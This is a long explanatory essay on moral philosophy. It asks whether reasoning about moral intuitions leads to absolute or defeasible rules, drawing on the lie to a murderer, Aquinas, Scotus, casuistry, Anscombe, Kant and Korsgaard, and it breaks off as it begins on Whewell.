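# Does systematic reasoning about moral intuitions lead to absolute principles or to defeasible ones?

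## The question and the terms it needs

Most people grow up with moral rules, such as not to lie, to keep promises, not to hurt others and to repay kindness. Philosophers call these rules common-sense morality. Since antiquity they have tried to systematize the rules by asking which ones hold, how firmly, and what justifies them, but they have never agreed on the result. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, came to think that the rule against lying holds without exception. Utilitarians, who in the classic version judge acts by the happiness they produce, keep one abstract principle and treat the everyday rules as useful approximations to it. W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, kept several duties, each of which can give way to another. A few recent philosophers, the particularists, deny that sound moral judgement depends on principles.

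### A lie to a murderer

An old example shows the disagreement. A friend runs into your house and hides. A man with a drawn sword follows, plainly meaning to kill him, and asks you whether your friend is there. If you refuse to say yes or no, the man will kill you too. You believe your friend is in the next room. May you say that he is not?

Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, explains that Augustine gave this case its formal shape in antiquity and that it was a stock exercise in academic disputations long before the 1790s. Textbooks usually credit it to Kant and call it "the murderer at the door", but Timmermann also points out that the version the French writer Benjamin Constant turned against Kant has no door. Kant replied in 1797, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, that the lie would still be wrong.

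Suppose that your friend is where you think he is, that the murderer will believe whatever you tell him, and that only a lie will save a life. The threat already rules out silence. Readers who dislike the dilemma tend to dispute the other facts. Kant points out that the friend may have slipped out unnoticed, in which case the lie could send the murderer out of the house to meet him. Some time before Kant, the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis suggested that the truth might do no harm, since the murderer may take it for a lie. These are fair points about real emergencies, but they don't answer the moral question.

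To lie, in this example, is to assert what you do not believe. This definition leaves open whether lying is wrong, but others are narrower. The jurists whom Kant quotes counted a false declaration as a lie only if it injured someone, and Timmermann reports that in the 1770s Kant himself allowed that some untrue assertions were not lies. With a narrow enough definition, someone can say "never lie" and still mislead the murderer, because misleading him no longer counts as lying. The rule then has no exceptions only because the definition excludes them. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the parallel with murder: if the word means "wrongful killing", then "murder is always wrong" is true but uninformative.

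### Intuitions, and the two jobs of a principle

Most people who hear the case think at once that you may lie, and many think that you must. This is a moral intuition, a moral judgement that seems true on consideration without being inferred from another judgement. Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, sets out a common account on which intuitions resemble the way things look. A stick half under water looks bent, which is some reason to believe that it is bent, until a better-supported view removes that reason. On this account, intuitions are fallible in the same way, and a person can still have one after ceasing to believe it.

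Intuitions can concern general claims as well as single cases, so they don't always favour exceptions. For example, it can seem evident that a promise gives you a reason to keep it, or that if one thing is better than a second and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. Someone who finds it evident that lying is wrong is relying on intuition, and so is someone who finds it evident that you may lie to the murderer. Often the same person has both intuitions, and the problem arises because they conflict.

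Some intuitions deserve more trust than others. A considered judgement is a moral judgement that someone makes with care and confidence, free of obvious sources of error such as haste, anger or a stake in the answer. The philosopher John Rawls built his method on such judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), he sometimes revised a judgement to fit a principle and sometimes revised the principle to fit a judgement, aiming to make them fit together. He called that state reflective equilibrium.

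A moral principle can serve as a standard, which explains what makes acts right or wrong, or as a guide, which is a rule to deliberate by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" states what success consists in but is nearly useless for deciding what to buy, while "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. Most utilitarians treat their first principle as a standard. They think it explains why acts are right, but that ordinary people do better to deliberate with maxims about truth and promises than to add up happiness. Kant seems to have meant his own first principle, the categorical imperative (act only on a maxim that you can will as a universal law), to be both a standard and a guide.

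Someone could think "never lie" is false as a standard, since some lies are right, but still the best guide for people as they are, since people who allow themselves exceptions find too many. Väyrynen notes that a rule too simple to be accurate may be a valuable guide because it simplifies. So evidence that a strict rule works well in practice is not by itself evidence that it states what makes acts wrong. Even a good guide leaves something to judgement. In an example Väyrynen borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a park bans vehicles, and somebody has to decide whether a jeep mounted as a war memorial counts as one.

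### Four answers about "do not lie"

Taken as a claim about what makes acts wrong, "do not lie" might have any of four statuses.

The principle against lying may be an absolute rule, which may never be broken, whatever the consequences. In that case, you must not tell the murderer that your friend is elsewhere. It may identify something that always counts against an act but can be outweighed, in which case you should lie, though the fact that you are lying still counts against what you do. It may be a default that holds in normal conditions, in which case you may lie because conditions are not normal when a man is hunting your friend with a sword. Or there may be no such principle, in which case you should lie because of the details of this situation, and you can see that you should even if no general claim about lying is true.

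Three of these answers recommend the same act, so the famous case distinguishes only the absolutist from the other positions. Distinguishing those positions from each other requires further distinctions and further cases.

Ross holds that lying always counts against an act, though not always decisively. He calls such a consideration a prima facie duty, which he defines as a characteristic an act has because it is of a certain kind. An act with this characteristic would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. His standard example is keeping a promise. He apologises for the label because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove illusory, and because what he means is not strictly a duty. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", meaning "as far as it goes".

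Promises also show two ways in which a reason can be defeated. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but you could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross says that you should help, but that the promise still matters, so you feel compunction about breaking it and owe your friend some amends. The reason to help has outweighed the reason to keep the promise. Suppose instead that someone extracted the promise from you by threats or fraud. Many philosophers would say that this promise gives you no reason to keep it, so nothing needs to outweigh it, and you owe no amends. The circumstances have undercut the reason or, in Väyrynen's vocabulary, disabled it. A defeasible principle supports a verdict unless something defeats it in either of these ways.

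The contrast applies to lying. In liar's poker, players ought to lie, and it would be odd for them to feel even slightly guilty about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral reasoning adapts this example from the particularist Jonathan Dancy. Dancy generalises from such examples to holism about reasons, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

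It is hard to settle whether the murderer's case is one of outweighing or of undercutting. Defenders of defaults disagree about how a default gives way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on particularism, Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as including an unstated clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one on the facts at hand. Mark Lance and Margaret Little allow for that, but also for circumstances, such as a game, in which the rule no longer has a point. Ross's account can also support either reading. He derives the duty not to lie from an implicit promise people make when they enter into conversation. The murderer has forced you into the conversation at the point of a sword, and if promises made under duress give no reason to keep them, a follower of Ross might conclude that there was no duty to outweigh in this case.

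### Exceptions, deduction and agreement

The question of whether systematic moral thinking leads to absolute principles combines at least three others: whether the resulting principles have no exceptions, whether they can be deduced from a few premises, and whether different people who reason carefully arrive at the same ones. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, though writers often assume that a rule derived from a first principle must be strict, or that everybody would accept a strict rule.

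Exceptions and deduction come apart in both directions, as the rule against lying shows:

| | Derived from a more basic principle | Held without derivation |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Kant's duty of truthfulness | A commandment that someone simply accepts as binding |
| Can give way | A utilitarian's "do not lie" | The prima facie duty not to lie, for someone who takes it as basic |

The first principle of utilitarianism, that the right act is always the one that produces the most good, has no exceptions. Applying it strictly creates exceptions to more specific rules such as "do not lie". Lies usually do harm, so the rule is usually sound, but when a lie would do more good than the truth, lying is the right act under the first principle.

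Ross, by contrast, claims that his basic duties are self-evident, as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, but that each can be outweighed by another. His view also shows that asking whether a principle has exceptions requires specifying the kind of principle. Väyrynen separates overall principles, about what one ought to do all things considered, from contributory ones, about what counts for or against an act. Ross rejects the overall principle "One ought never to lie" but thinks the contributory principle "That an act is a lie counts against it" always holds. He denies that anyone can calculate from contributory principles what to do when they conflict, and says people have only more or less probable opinions in such cases.

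A proposition is self-evident, in the sense now standard, if you are justified in believing it when you adequately understand it. It need not be obvious, and people can miss it. The history that Bedke recounts gives little reason to expect self-evidence to bring consensus. Samuel Clarke, in the early eighteenth century, found three fundamental duties: piety towards God, equity and love towards others, and self-preservation. Richard Price, later in the century, had a longer list that included gratitude and veracity. Ross listed seven duties, none of them to God. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who also appealed to self-evidence, arrived at principles from which he argued that everyone should maximise happiness. Ross can only recommend further reflection to readers who do not find his duties evident.

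People also agree about cases without sharing any principles. A utilitarian, Ross and a particularist would all say you should break the trivial promise to prevent the accident, each for a different reason. Some people who share every principle still disagree about cases because they weigh the same considerations differently.

### Being unsure of a rule that has no exceptions

Whether a rule has exceptions is a separate question from whether someone might have to give up believing it. A mathematician who is ninety per cent sure of a theorem about all prime numbers does not think that it holds for ninety per cent of them. In the same way, a person can think it likely, though not certain, that lying is always wrong, without thinking that it is only usually wrong. The two questions are commonly confused, and the word "defeasible" makes this easy because philosophers use it in two ways. They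 call a principle defeasible when something can defeat it in a particular case, and they call a belief's justification defeasible when later evidence could remove it.

Kant's own career is an example. In the 1770s, on Timmermann's account, he explained the wrong of lying by a tacit social contract for exchanging information, which allowed untruths in certain extreme cases. By the 1790s he held that not lying is an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. The later rule is no less absolute because he had once believed something else, and he could have changed his mind again. He did write, in the 1797 essay, that a man who is asked whether he means to speak the truth, and who first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already potentially a liar. But there he was condemning the search for loopholes when it is time to speak, which is no reason to stop examining the rule at other times.

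Being certain of a defeasible principle is just as coherent. Ross is certain that promises count morally and that other considerations can outweigh them. He is unsure about the verdict in a particular case, where we take what he calls a moral risk whichever way we act.

The positions differ mostly over questions that arise after the verdict on the murderer. The absolutist has to say what happens when telling the truth would lead to thousands of deaths instead of one, or when two absolute rules conflict. Ross and the holists disagree about whether the fact that an act is a lie always counts against it. Only particularists deny that the judgement "you may lie here" must rest on some general truth. All of them have to decide which to revise when a confident judgement about a case contradicts a confident principle, and what to conclude when careful people reason in the same way and reach different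 conclusions.

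## Natural law and casuistry on which rules have exceptions

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that careful reasoning from one set of starting points leads to both absolute and defeasible rules. In his view, "Return what someone has left in your keeping" has a few exceptions, but "Do not lie" has none, even when a lie would save a life. He reached these conclusions in his *Summa Theologiae*, as part of a theory of natural law, the moral law that people can know by reason.

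### Aquinas on goods left in trust

Aquinas compares moral reasoning with proof. Every proof starts from something unproved, such as the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at once. He thinks action has starting points too, and in *Whether synderesis is a special power of the soul* he calls the natural habit of holding them synderesis. He says no one errs about these principles. The most basic, he writes in *The Natural Law*, is that people ought to do and pursue good and avoid evil.

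By itself, that principle rules out very little. Aquinas gives it content by asking what human beings are naturally inclined towards, and he names staying alive, bringing up children, knowing the truth about God and living in society. People recognise these as goods by reason, so more specific precepts follow, such as not offending the people one has to live with. In an article on the moral precepts of the Old Law, he sorts precepts by how hard they are to know. "Do evil to no one" needs no teaching, most of the Ten Commandments take very little reflection, and the wise discover some precepts only after long inquiry.

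The angles of a triangle add up to two right angles everywhere, whether or not people know it, but whether a derived moral precept holds depends on the circumstances. The principle that it is always right to act in accordance with reason seems to imply that you should return goods left with you for safe keeping. Aquinas says that this is true "in the greater number of cases", in line with Aristotle's view of ethical generalisations. If the owner wants the goods in order to attack your country, returning them would be harmful and therefore unreasonable, so the principle that supported the rule now counts against following it.

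He adds that the rule fails more often as it becomes more specific. If the goods must be returned in a certain manner and with certain precautions, the rule can fail in more ways. "Return them to the owner in person on the agreed day" fails when the owner is in hospital as well as when he is planning treason. But these conditions specify how to return the goods. A clause specifying when not to return them, such as "unless he means to use them for treason", would remove a failure, and the example does not prove that a list of such clauses could never be complete.

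Part of the duty remains even when the exception applies. In an article on restitution, Aquinas says that if returning a thing would do grave harm, you still may not keep it for yourself. You must hold it until a suitable time or give it to someone who will guard it better. Ross similarly thinks that breaking a promise leaves you owing amends, but he explains the exception by asking which of two duties is weightier, while Aquinas asks what the reason for the rule requires in that case.

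He attributes disagreement about derived rules to exceptions, but also to passion and bad habits, which can hide a sound rule from a whole people. As an example, he cites Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. Such blindness is hard to tell from a real exception, because in both cases someone sincerely denies that the rule applies.

### Why lying is different

Aquinas holds that lying is bad in itself. He argues in *Lying* that words are by nature signs of what a speaker thinks, so asserting what you do not think misuses them. He also relies on the general principle that an act is good only if everything about it is right, so one defect is enough to make it bad. This principle allows a single theory to produce both rules with exceptions and rules without them. Returning goods is ordinarily good, but the rule has exceptions because one bad circumstance can make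 the act bad. The rule against lying has none, since a good purpose doesn't remove the defect already in a lie.

Aquinas holds that you may not lie even to prevent a murder, though you may prudently hide the truth. One objection is that a false belief does less harm than a killing, so the lie is justified, just as a surgeon may amputate a limb to save the body. Aquinas replies that harm to the hearer is only part of what is wrong with lying, and that you may not use a wrongful act to rescue someone. But an absolute rule need not make every violation equally grave. Aquinas considers a lie told to save a life much less serious than one told to injure. He says God rewarded the midwives who lied to protect Hebrew infants, though for their benevolence and not for the lie.

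The same article treats promises more leniently. If you meant to keep your word when you gave it, you did not lie, and a change in the situation may excuse you from keeping it. Aquinas follows Seneca in holding that a promise binds only while conditions stay the same. The rules against lying and breaking promises both concern trust, but on his account only the rule about promises has exceptions.

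The weak point is the premise about words. Nobody thinks it wrong to walk on your hands for fun, though hands are not for walking, so anyone who argues from natural purpose has to explain why misusing speech is worse. Defenders of the prohibition have offered other grounds. In *On the Ethics of Lying*, Coyle (2025) tests seven philosophical arguments against lying on the case of Nazis searching a house for Jewish refugees, and concludes that only one of them appears to permit the lie. He nevertheless thinks an eighth, theological ground is the strongest, so his analysis gives only limited support to someone who wants to establish an absolute rule by reason alone.

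### Killing, and what God could permit

Aquinas also holds that nobody may kill an innocent person, even for the common good. But in the Bible, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son. God also tells the Israelites to carry off Egyptian property and the prophet Hosea to marry an adulteress. These cases are awkward for Aquinas because, if the Ten Commandments belong to an unchangeable natural law, God seems to have suspended that law three times.

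In *Can dispensations be granted from the precepts of the Decalogue?*, Aquinas argues that God suspended none of the commandments. The commandment against killing forbids only undue killing. Executing a criminal is not undue, so it is not homicide in the relevant sense. Abraham would not have committed homicide by killing Isaac either, because God is the lord of life and death. The Israelites did not steal from the Egyptians, because God had made the goods theirs. Aquinas holds that the commandments never change, but that whether a particular act counts as homicide or theft can change, sometimes by God's authority and sometimes by human authority.

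This keeps the rule absolute but makes it less useful as a guide. "Never kill unduly" has no exceptions because "unduly" already excludes them, much as "murder is wrong" has none if murder means wrongful killing. To apply the rule, you must already know which killings are due. "Never kill the innocent" gives more guidance, since you can often establish that someone is innocent before deciding whether you may kill him. But Aquinas allows killing even the innocent at God's command.

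John Duns Scotus, who wrote a generation later, thought the manoeuvre failed. *Duns Scotus* (2011) quotes his discussion in Allan Wolter's translation. Scotus asks whether God could make an act permissible for Abraham while the same act, in exactly the same circumstances, stayed forbidden to someone else. If God could, the prohibition is not a necessary truth, and saying that the act has changed its kind does not help.

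Scotus therefore counts a precept as natural law in the strict sense only if it is self-evident from the meaning of its terms or follows deductively from precepts that are. Even God could not make such a precept false. The commandments about other people don't qualify, because one could still love God and reach one's final end if God had not commanded them. They are only "exceedingly in harmony" with natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* notes that the duty to worship on a particular day is not self-evident either, and that Scotus doubts whether even a duty to worship at some time or other qualifies. That leaves only the prohibitions on hating God, worshipping other gods and showing God irreverence as securely part of natural law in the strict sense.

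On this reading, God could have imposed a duty to honour cousins as well as parents, and only his will ultimately explains why he did not. Some recent scholars dispute so strong an emphasis on God's will, according to the encyclopedia. Either way, Scotus does not permit people to kill or steal, since only God can dispense from these commandments. He concludes that if a moral rule must follow strictly from self-evident premises, very few rules about how people treat each other qualify.

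### How casuists refined the ban on usury

Priests who heard confessions needed more than general precepts, because they had to tell a particular merchant or soldier whether he had sinned. The literature they produced gave casuistry its name. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, describes it as an ancient art of reasoning about cases to resolve moral dilemmas. Its modern defence is Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). According to *Something Completely Different*, the book places the high period of the practice between 1556 and 1656. Gaffney explains in his review that the book grew out of a project sponsored by the US Congress to find guidelines for research on human subjects. Jonsen and Toulmin had seen members of the project's commission agree about cases while giving quite different reasons.

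On their account, a casuist begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that no reasonable person disputes the verdict. He then changes one circumstance at a time and asks whether the new case still resembles the paradigm in the respect that made the verdict clear. When it doesn't, he records an exception and compares harder cases with this settled one.

Usury was their best example. In the paradigm case, a poor man borrows money for bread and the lender demands back more than he lent. Aquinas condemned this with an argument about things that are consumed when used. Someone who sells wine cannot charge the buyer once for the wine and again for drinking it. Aquinas thought money was similar because using it means spending it, so a lender who asks for the sum and a fee for its use charges twice. Matthew Advent explains the underlying principle as equality, which requires things exchanged to be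 equal in value.

Now suppose that the loan leaves the lender unable to repair his own roof, and rain ruins his stores. Asking the borrower to cover that loss looks like compensation rather than a fee for using money, and Aquinas accepted it. The case of a merchant who would otherwise have put the money into trade is harder, because he has lost only a profit he might have made. Aquinas refused him compensation on the ground that one cannot sell what one does not yet have, but many later theologians allowed it when the opportunity was real. In *Usury Redux*, Burke (2020) summarises the developed doctrine as holding that usury is taking interest on a loan without a just title, and that either loss suffered or profit forgone can supply that title.

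Investment raised further cases. A man who puts money into a partnership and shares the risk may share the profit, since he is not making a loan. He may also buy insurance, and he may sell an uncertain gain for a smaller certain one. By the sixteenth century some theologians defended making all three contracts with the same partner. Suppose an investor puts in 100 florins and expects a profit of 10. He gives up 3 to insure his capital and 2 to make the return certain, which leaves him a guaranteed 5. Each contract is lawful on its own, but together they are hard to distinguish from a loan at five per cent.

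This history can be read in two ways. Advent supports the charitable reading, that the principle stayed the same while its applications changed. He finds that Aquinas's later followers all accepted his argument against usury and disagreed only about which charges it covered. They could say that commerce had created new kinds of loan and that taking more than equality allows was still wrong. The triple contract is better evidence for the other reading, that the rule itself changed while its wording stayed the same. In three steps that each looked small, the casuists came to accept something very like the practice they had set out to condemn. The words "without a just title" were loose enough to permit this, just as "undue" had permitted exceptions to the ban on killing.

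### Probabilism and Pascal's complaint

Confessors often found that respected authorities disagreed. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed that one may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. A "probable" opinion here meant one that was worthy of approval because good arguments or serious authors supported it. The humane rationale for this doctrine, called probabilism, was that a seriously doubtful law does not clearly bind anyone, and that a priest should not condemn a penitent for siding with one competent theologian against another.

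Blaise Pascal attacked casuistry in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). His narrator interviews an amiable Jesuit who explains, with citations, that a single learned author can make an opinion probable. Pascal charged that a penitent could then find an excuse for nearly anything. A gentleman could kill to avoid the disgrace of a slap, so long as he directed his intention towards defending his honour rather than taking revenge. A lender could sell goods on credit at a high price and immediately buy them back for less in cash, which earned him interest without any loan.

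Jonsen and Toulmin accept that some casuists were lax but reply that Pascal attacked the abuse of casuistry, not the method itself. They have a point. That nobody may kill over a slap is a judgement about a case, and a good way to defend it is to compare the case with clear cases of self-defence, since a slap threatens no one's life. Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that one may kill over a slap in 1679, along with dozens of other lax propositions, and the Church continued to reason about cases.

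The reply works less well for probabilism in its loosest form. Suppose ten sound authors are each strict on nine of ten matters and mistakenly lenient on the tenth, and each is lenient on a different matter. A penitent who may follow any one of them on any matter can collect all ten permissions and live in a way that every one of the ten would condemn. The fault lies in the rule for using authorities, which a casuist can give up while still reasoning from paradigms.

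### The modern case for absolutes

Elizabeth Anscombe revived the strict side of this tradition in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She coined the word "consequentialism" there for the view, which she found in English moral philosophy since Sidgwick, that any kind of act could be justified by its consequences. She contrasted it with an older ethic that forbids certain acts whatever the consequences, such as choosing to kill the innocent or having a court punish a man for what he did not do. She wrote of someone who thinks in advance that having a court execute an innocent person might be open to consideration: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

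She did not claim that every rule of justice is like this. Using another person's property without permission is normally unjust, but she allowed that it may not be when there is no other way to divert a flood. Her distinction between what is unjust in the circumstances and what is unjust in itself resembles the one Aquinas drew between withholding goods and lying. Her refusal to argue will not persuade a doubter, but it does express something about how just people deliberate, since most of us would think less of a judge who weighed up framing a prisoner and then decided against it.

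Anscombe's other contribution was to show why absolute rules need a distinction between what people intend and what they foresee. In her example, a man who supports a child must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support for the child. Sidgwick held people responsible for all the consequences they foresee, so on his view the man would have to compare the two outcomes. Anscombe thought this leaves every prohibition open to exceptions, because any refusal to do what is prohibited could have terrible results.

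In *Moral Absolutes* (1991), the legal philosopher John Finnis argues that moral norms without exceptions are all prohibitions. Nobody can fulfil every duty to help, but a person can always refrain from acting, and so can obey all the prohibitions at once. Each norm identifies the forbidden act by what the agent intends, as an end or as a means, without words like "unjust" or "undue". Finnis also argues that basic human goods such as life and knowledge have no common measure. If so, nobody can show that destroying one person's life produces more good overall, which is how a consequentialist would justify it. A critic can accept that life is hard to compare with knowledge and still think that five deaths are worse than one.

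### Does intention preserve the rule?

Finnis's formula improves on "undue killing" in one respect, because people can tell what it forbids before deciding whether a bombing is justified. Whether a bomber intends civilian deaths depends on his plan, and people who disagree about the ethics of war can agree on what he intends. If he needs the deaths to break the enemy's morale, for example, he intends them.

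It also forbids less than a ban on causing death would. Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, argues that Aquinas himself forbade causing foreseeable innocent deaths, even in a just war, and that successors from Cajetan and Vitoria onwards permitted causing such deaths in cases of necessity. Aquinas does not treat the question directly, so Weiss bases this reading on general remarks, and it remains open to challenge. If Weiss is right, the later tradition kept an absolute rule by no longer applying it to a large class of killings. Defenders of double effect, the doctrine that one may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm one may not intend, think the narrower rule is correct.

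The more serious worry is that an agent can redescribe the plan. Anscombe herself complained, in *War and Murder* (1961), about people who treat intention as a little speech one makes to oneself. Pascal's gentleman does this when he tells himself that he is killing for honour and not revenge. Anscombe looked instead at what the agent is doing and why. The gentleman's private thoughts about honour make no difference, because he defends his honour by killing the man.

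That remedy leaves some cases unsettled. Germain Grisez, Finnis's collaborator, begins his treatment of killing in *Living a Christian Life* with what it is to intend a death. The definition matters when, for example, a baby is stuck during birth and a surgeon can save the mother only by crushing the baby's skull. Finnis, Grisez and Joseph Boyle argued in *"Direct" and "Indirect"* (2001) that the surgeon need not intend the death, since the plan requires only a smaller skull and would still succeed if the baby somehow survived. Many people who share their belief in absolutes find this impossible to believe. If the three are right, the prohibition protects people less than its wording suggests. If they are wrong, its defenders need some account of which effects are too close to an act to leave out of the intention.

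Defining the act by intention has the opposite effect with lying. Aquinas defines a lie by the intention to state what is false, so a man who says what he believes to be false has lied, even if it turns out to be true or he says it to a murderer. The definition also applies when the verdict is unwelcome. A definition by intention preserves a rule when people can apply it without first deciding which acts ought to be allowed. The disputes over killing arise where defenders of such a definition have not yet managed to apply it that way.

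Even a successful definition would settle only part of what people owe each other. Finnis thinks that causing a foreseen death can be wrong when nobody intended it. The agent must still ask whether it is fair to impose that risk on those people for that purpose, which depends on the numbers, the alternatives and who would benefit.

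## Kant, Whewell and Donagan on deducing moral rules

Scotus doubted that rules about how people treat each other follow strictly from self-evident premises. Kant was sure that many of them do, and that reason alone supplies the premise, with no appeal to God's commands or to the natural purpose of speech. William Whewell, in Victorian Cambridge, and Alan Donagan, in 1970s Chicago, later tried to set out common-sense morality as a system with axioms.

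Deducing moral rules from one principle is attractive because it shows why the rules belong together and what to do about a case that none of them mentions. Someone who holds "do not lie", "do not steal" and "help people in need" as separate rules cannot answer either question. The principle also gives her a reason to drop an inherited rule that doesn't follow from it, so deduction can correct common sense as well as organise it.

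### The lying promise

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) uses the rule against lying as its model of a moral law. Timmermann (2025) explains why in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant's 1797 essay. Kant says everyone must admit that "do not lie" binds all rational beings, human or not, so the rule must be based on reason alone and not on facts about human nature. Timmermann thinks Kant overstates the rule's reach, because Kant himself later imagined rational beings who could only think aloud, and a rule against lying would not apply to creatures who cannot hide a thought.

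Kant claims that reason supplies the categorical imperative. He tries its first version, the Formula of Universal Law, on a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it with a promise he knows he won't keep. The test goes like this:

1. State the maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it by promising to repay, though I know I never will."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who needs money does the same, as if by a law of nature.
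3. Ask whether the maxim could still work there. It could not, because lenders would laugh at such promises and keep their money.
4. If a maxim gets past the third step, ask whether you could rationally want such a world. "I will never help anyone" fails here. People could live that way, but everybody sometimes needs help.

A maxim that fails at the third step violates a perfect duty, which rules out a particular kind of action. A maxim that fails only at the fourth step violates an imperfect duty, which requires you to adopt an aim, such as helping others, but doesn't specify how much you must do to pursue it.

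Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads the contradiction as a practical one: if everybody made false promises to get cash, the method would stop working. The third step doesn't depend on a prediction that the false promise will ruin public trust, and a single false promise would not ruin it. The borrower relies on other people to keep the promises that make his own believable, though his need for money is no different from theirs. This explains well what is wrong with the false promise, and it doesn't depend on any view about happiness or God.

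Kant's argument against the lying promise doesn't show that every lie is wrong. His test applies to maxims, which include a purpose and circumstances, and people lie for different purposes in different circumstances. Korsgaard points out that false stories told as jokes pass the test, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. AskPhilosophers raises the same issue about the murderer at the door, since we can't apply the test to the householder's lie without first specifying the maxim behind it. "I will lie whenever it suits me" fails, but "I will lie when only a lie can stop a murder" might pass. Kant would need a further argument to get from the lying promise to an absolute rule, and in the 1797 essay he relies on a different argument.

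### Kant's reply to Constant

According to Timmermann, Kant had published no defence of an absolute duty of truthfulness before Constant accused him of believing in one. Constant reasoned that every duty corresponds to a right in someone else. He concluded that nobody owes the murderer the truth, because there is no right to a truth that injures others.

Kant answers that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, because truth isn't a possession you can grant to one person and refuse to another. He thinks you owe truthfulness to everyone. Someone who lies does what he can to make people stop believing statements in general, and all rights based on contracts depend on that belief. So a lie wrongs mankind even when it injures no individual.

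Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by Michaelis. His criticism seems right. Everyone knows that courts refuse to enforce contracts signed at gunpoint, yet people still make contracts. A well-known permission to lie when threatened with a sword would be no more dangerous than this rule.

Kant also has to explain why the truthful householder isn't partly to blame for the murder. He distinguishes doing harm from doing wrong. On his view, if your true answer leads the murderer to your friend, you caused the death only by accident, since duty left you no choice. But if you lie, you must answer for whatever follows, even in court and even if you couldn't have foreseen it. Korsgaard finds a reasonable idea behind this. If you tell someone the truth, what he does next is up to him, whereas a liar tries to make the other person's decision for him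 and so takes on responsibility for the result. She adds that lying may still be worth that risk.

Kant's most general argument in the essay is against exceptions as such. Constant had said that people should never abandon a true principle, but that they often need a "middle principle" to apply it. For example, the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them would destroy a large society if taken literally, but it works once citizens can take part through representatives. Kant allows middle principles that specify how a principle applies, but not ones that make exceptions to it, because an exception destroys the universality that makes something a principle.

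This confuses two kinds of universality, applying to every person and having no exceptions. "Never lie, except to someone who is forcing you to help with a murder" applies to every person just as "never lie" does. It is less simple, but it favours nobody. If Kant wants to exclude such rules, he has to show that the exception is unjustified, not merely that the rule contains one.

Some sympathetic readers reply that the essay is about law, not ethics. Timmermann thinks this doesn't help, because what law in Kant's sense forbids is also morally forbidden, and Kant's ethical writings are just as strict. In them he bases the duty to be truthful on the claim that any untruthful declaration degrades the speaker. That claim would at least support an absolute rule, since the speaker degrades himself no matter whom he is talking to. But it is far from evident that someone who risks his life by lying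 to a killer has degraded himself.

### Korsgaard on the two formulas

Kant gave the categorical imperative in several versions and believed them equivalent. Korsgaard argues that two of them disagree about the murderer.

She supposes that the murderer conceals his purpose, as someone who hopes to get his way by asking questions probably would. If everybody lied to murderers in this position, the lie would still work, because the murderer thinks you don't know he is a murderer and so doesn't expect to be lied to. The maxim therefore survives the third step, and the Formula of Universal Law permits the lie.

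The Formula of Humanity requires you to treat humanity, in yourself and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant says that the victim of a lying promise "cannot possibly assent" to what the borrower is doing. Korsgaard takes "cannot" strictly. Someone who knows about a deception cannot go along with it as a deception. If you ask me for a loan and I willingly hand over the money knowing that you will never repay it, I haven't accepted your false promise, but have made you a gift or pretended to accept the promise. The same is true of every lie, including one told to a murderer, so on this reading the formula forbids them all.

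The first half of Korsgaard's argument has met more resistance than the second. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* holds that the universal-law test forbids the lie too. Korsgaard may be right about a murderer who hides his purpose, but she admits that universal lying might fail against murderers who announced theirs, since they would expect it. In the older versions of the story, the man arrives with his sword drawn, so his purpose is obvious. *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) objects that her account gives the same answer as Kant's in an important class of cases. Timmermann asks why we may lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one.

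Korsgaard's own example of a philanthropist shows a related difficulty. He pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money. You see through this and could get some of the money by lying. The test permits your lie for the same reason it permits the lie to the murderer. Korsgaard accepts this, though she thinks you would do better to tell him that his method is underhand. She sees some advantage in the result, because it means that people may not deceive others merely because they disapprove of their aims. Others lose this protection only by using deception or force themselves.

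To explain why you should lie to the murderer, Korsgaard adds the duty to help others and a duty of self-respect, since he is trying to use your honesty to kill someone. She then divides Kant's theory into two levels, following Rawls, who worked out what justice requires when everyone complies before asking what to do when they don't. The Formula of Humanity describes how people should treat each other in a world of good will. When they face evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and special principles govern what they do in the meantime. The Formula of Universal Law always applies. Korsgaard thus still deduces moral rules from respect for persons, but the resulting rule against lying is defeasible. On her reading, someone can accept Kant's first principles without accepting his answer about the murderer.

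### Whewell's five ideas

Kant illustrated his principle with a few examples, but Whewell, a philosopher and historian of science, wanted to cover the whole of morality. His *Elements of Morality* (1845) applies his theory of science to it. He held that all knowledge combines ideas with perceptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*. Geometry, for instance, needs the idea of space as well as observed shapes. New World Encyclopedia's *William Whewell* reports that he also thought observation and induction could lead people to necessary truths, which could not have been otherwise. He believed this had happened in mechanics, where people had to work with a confused idea of force for centuries before they could see that its basic laws were necessary.

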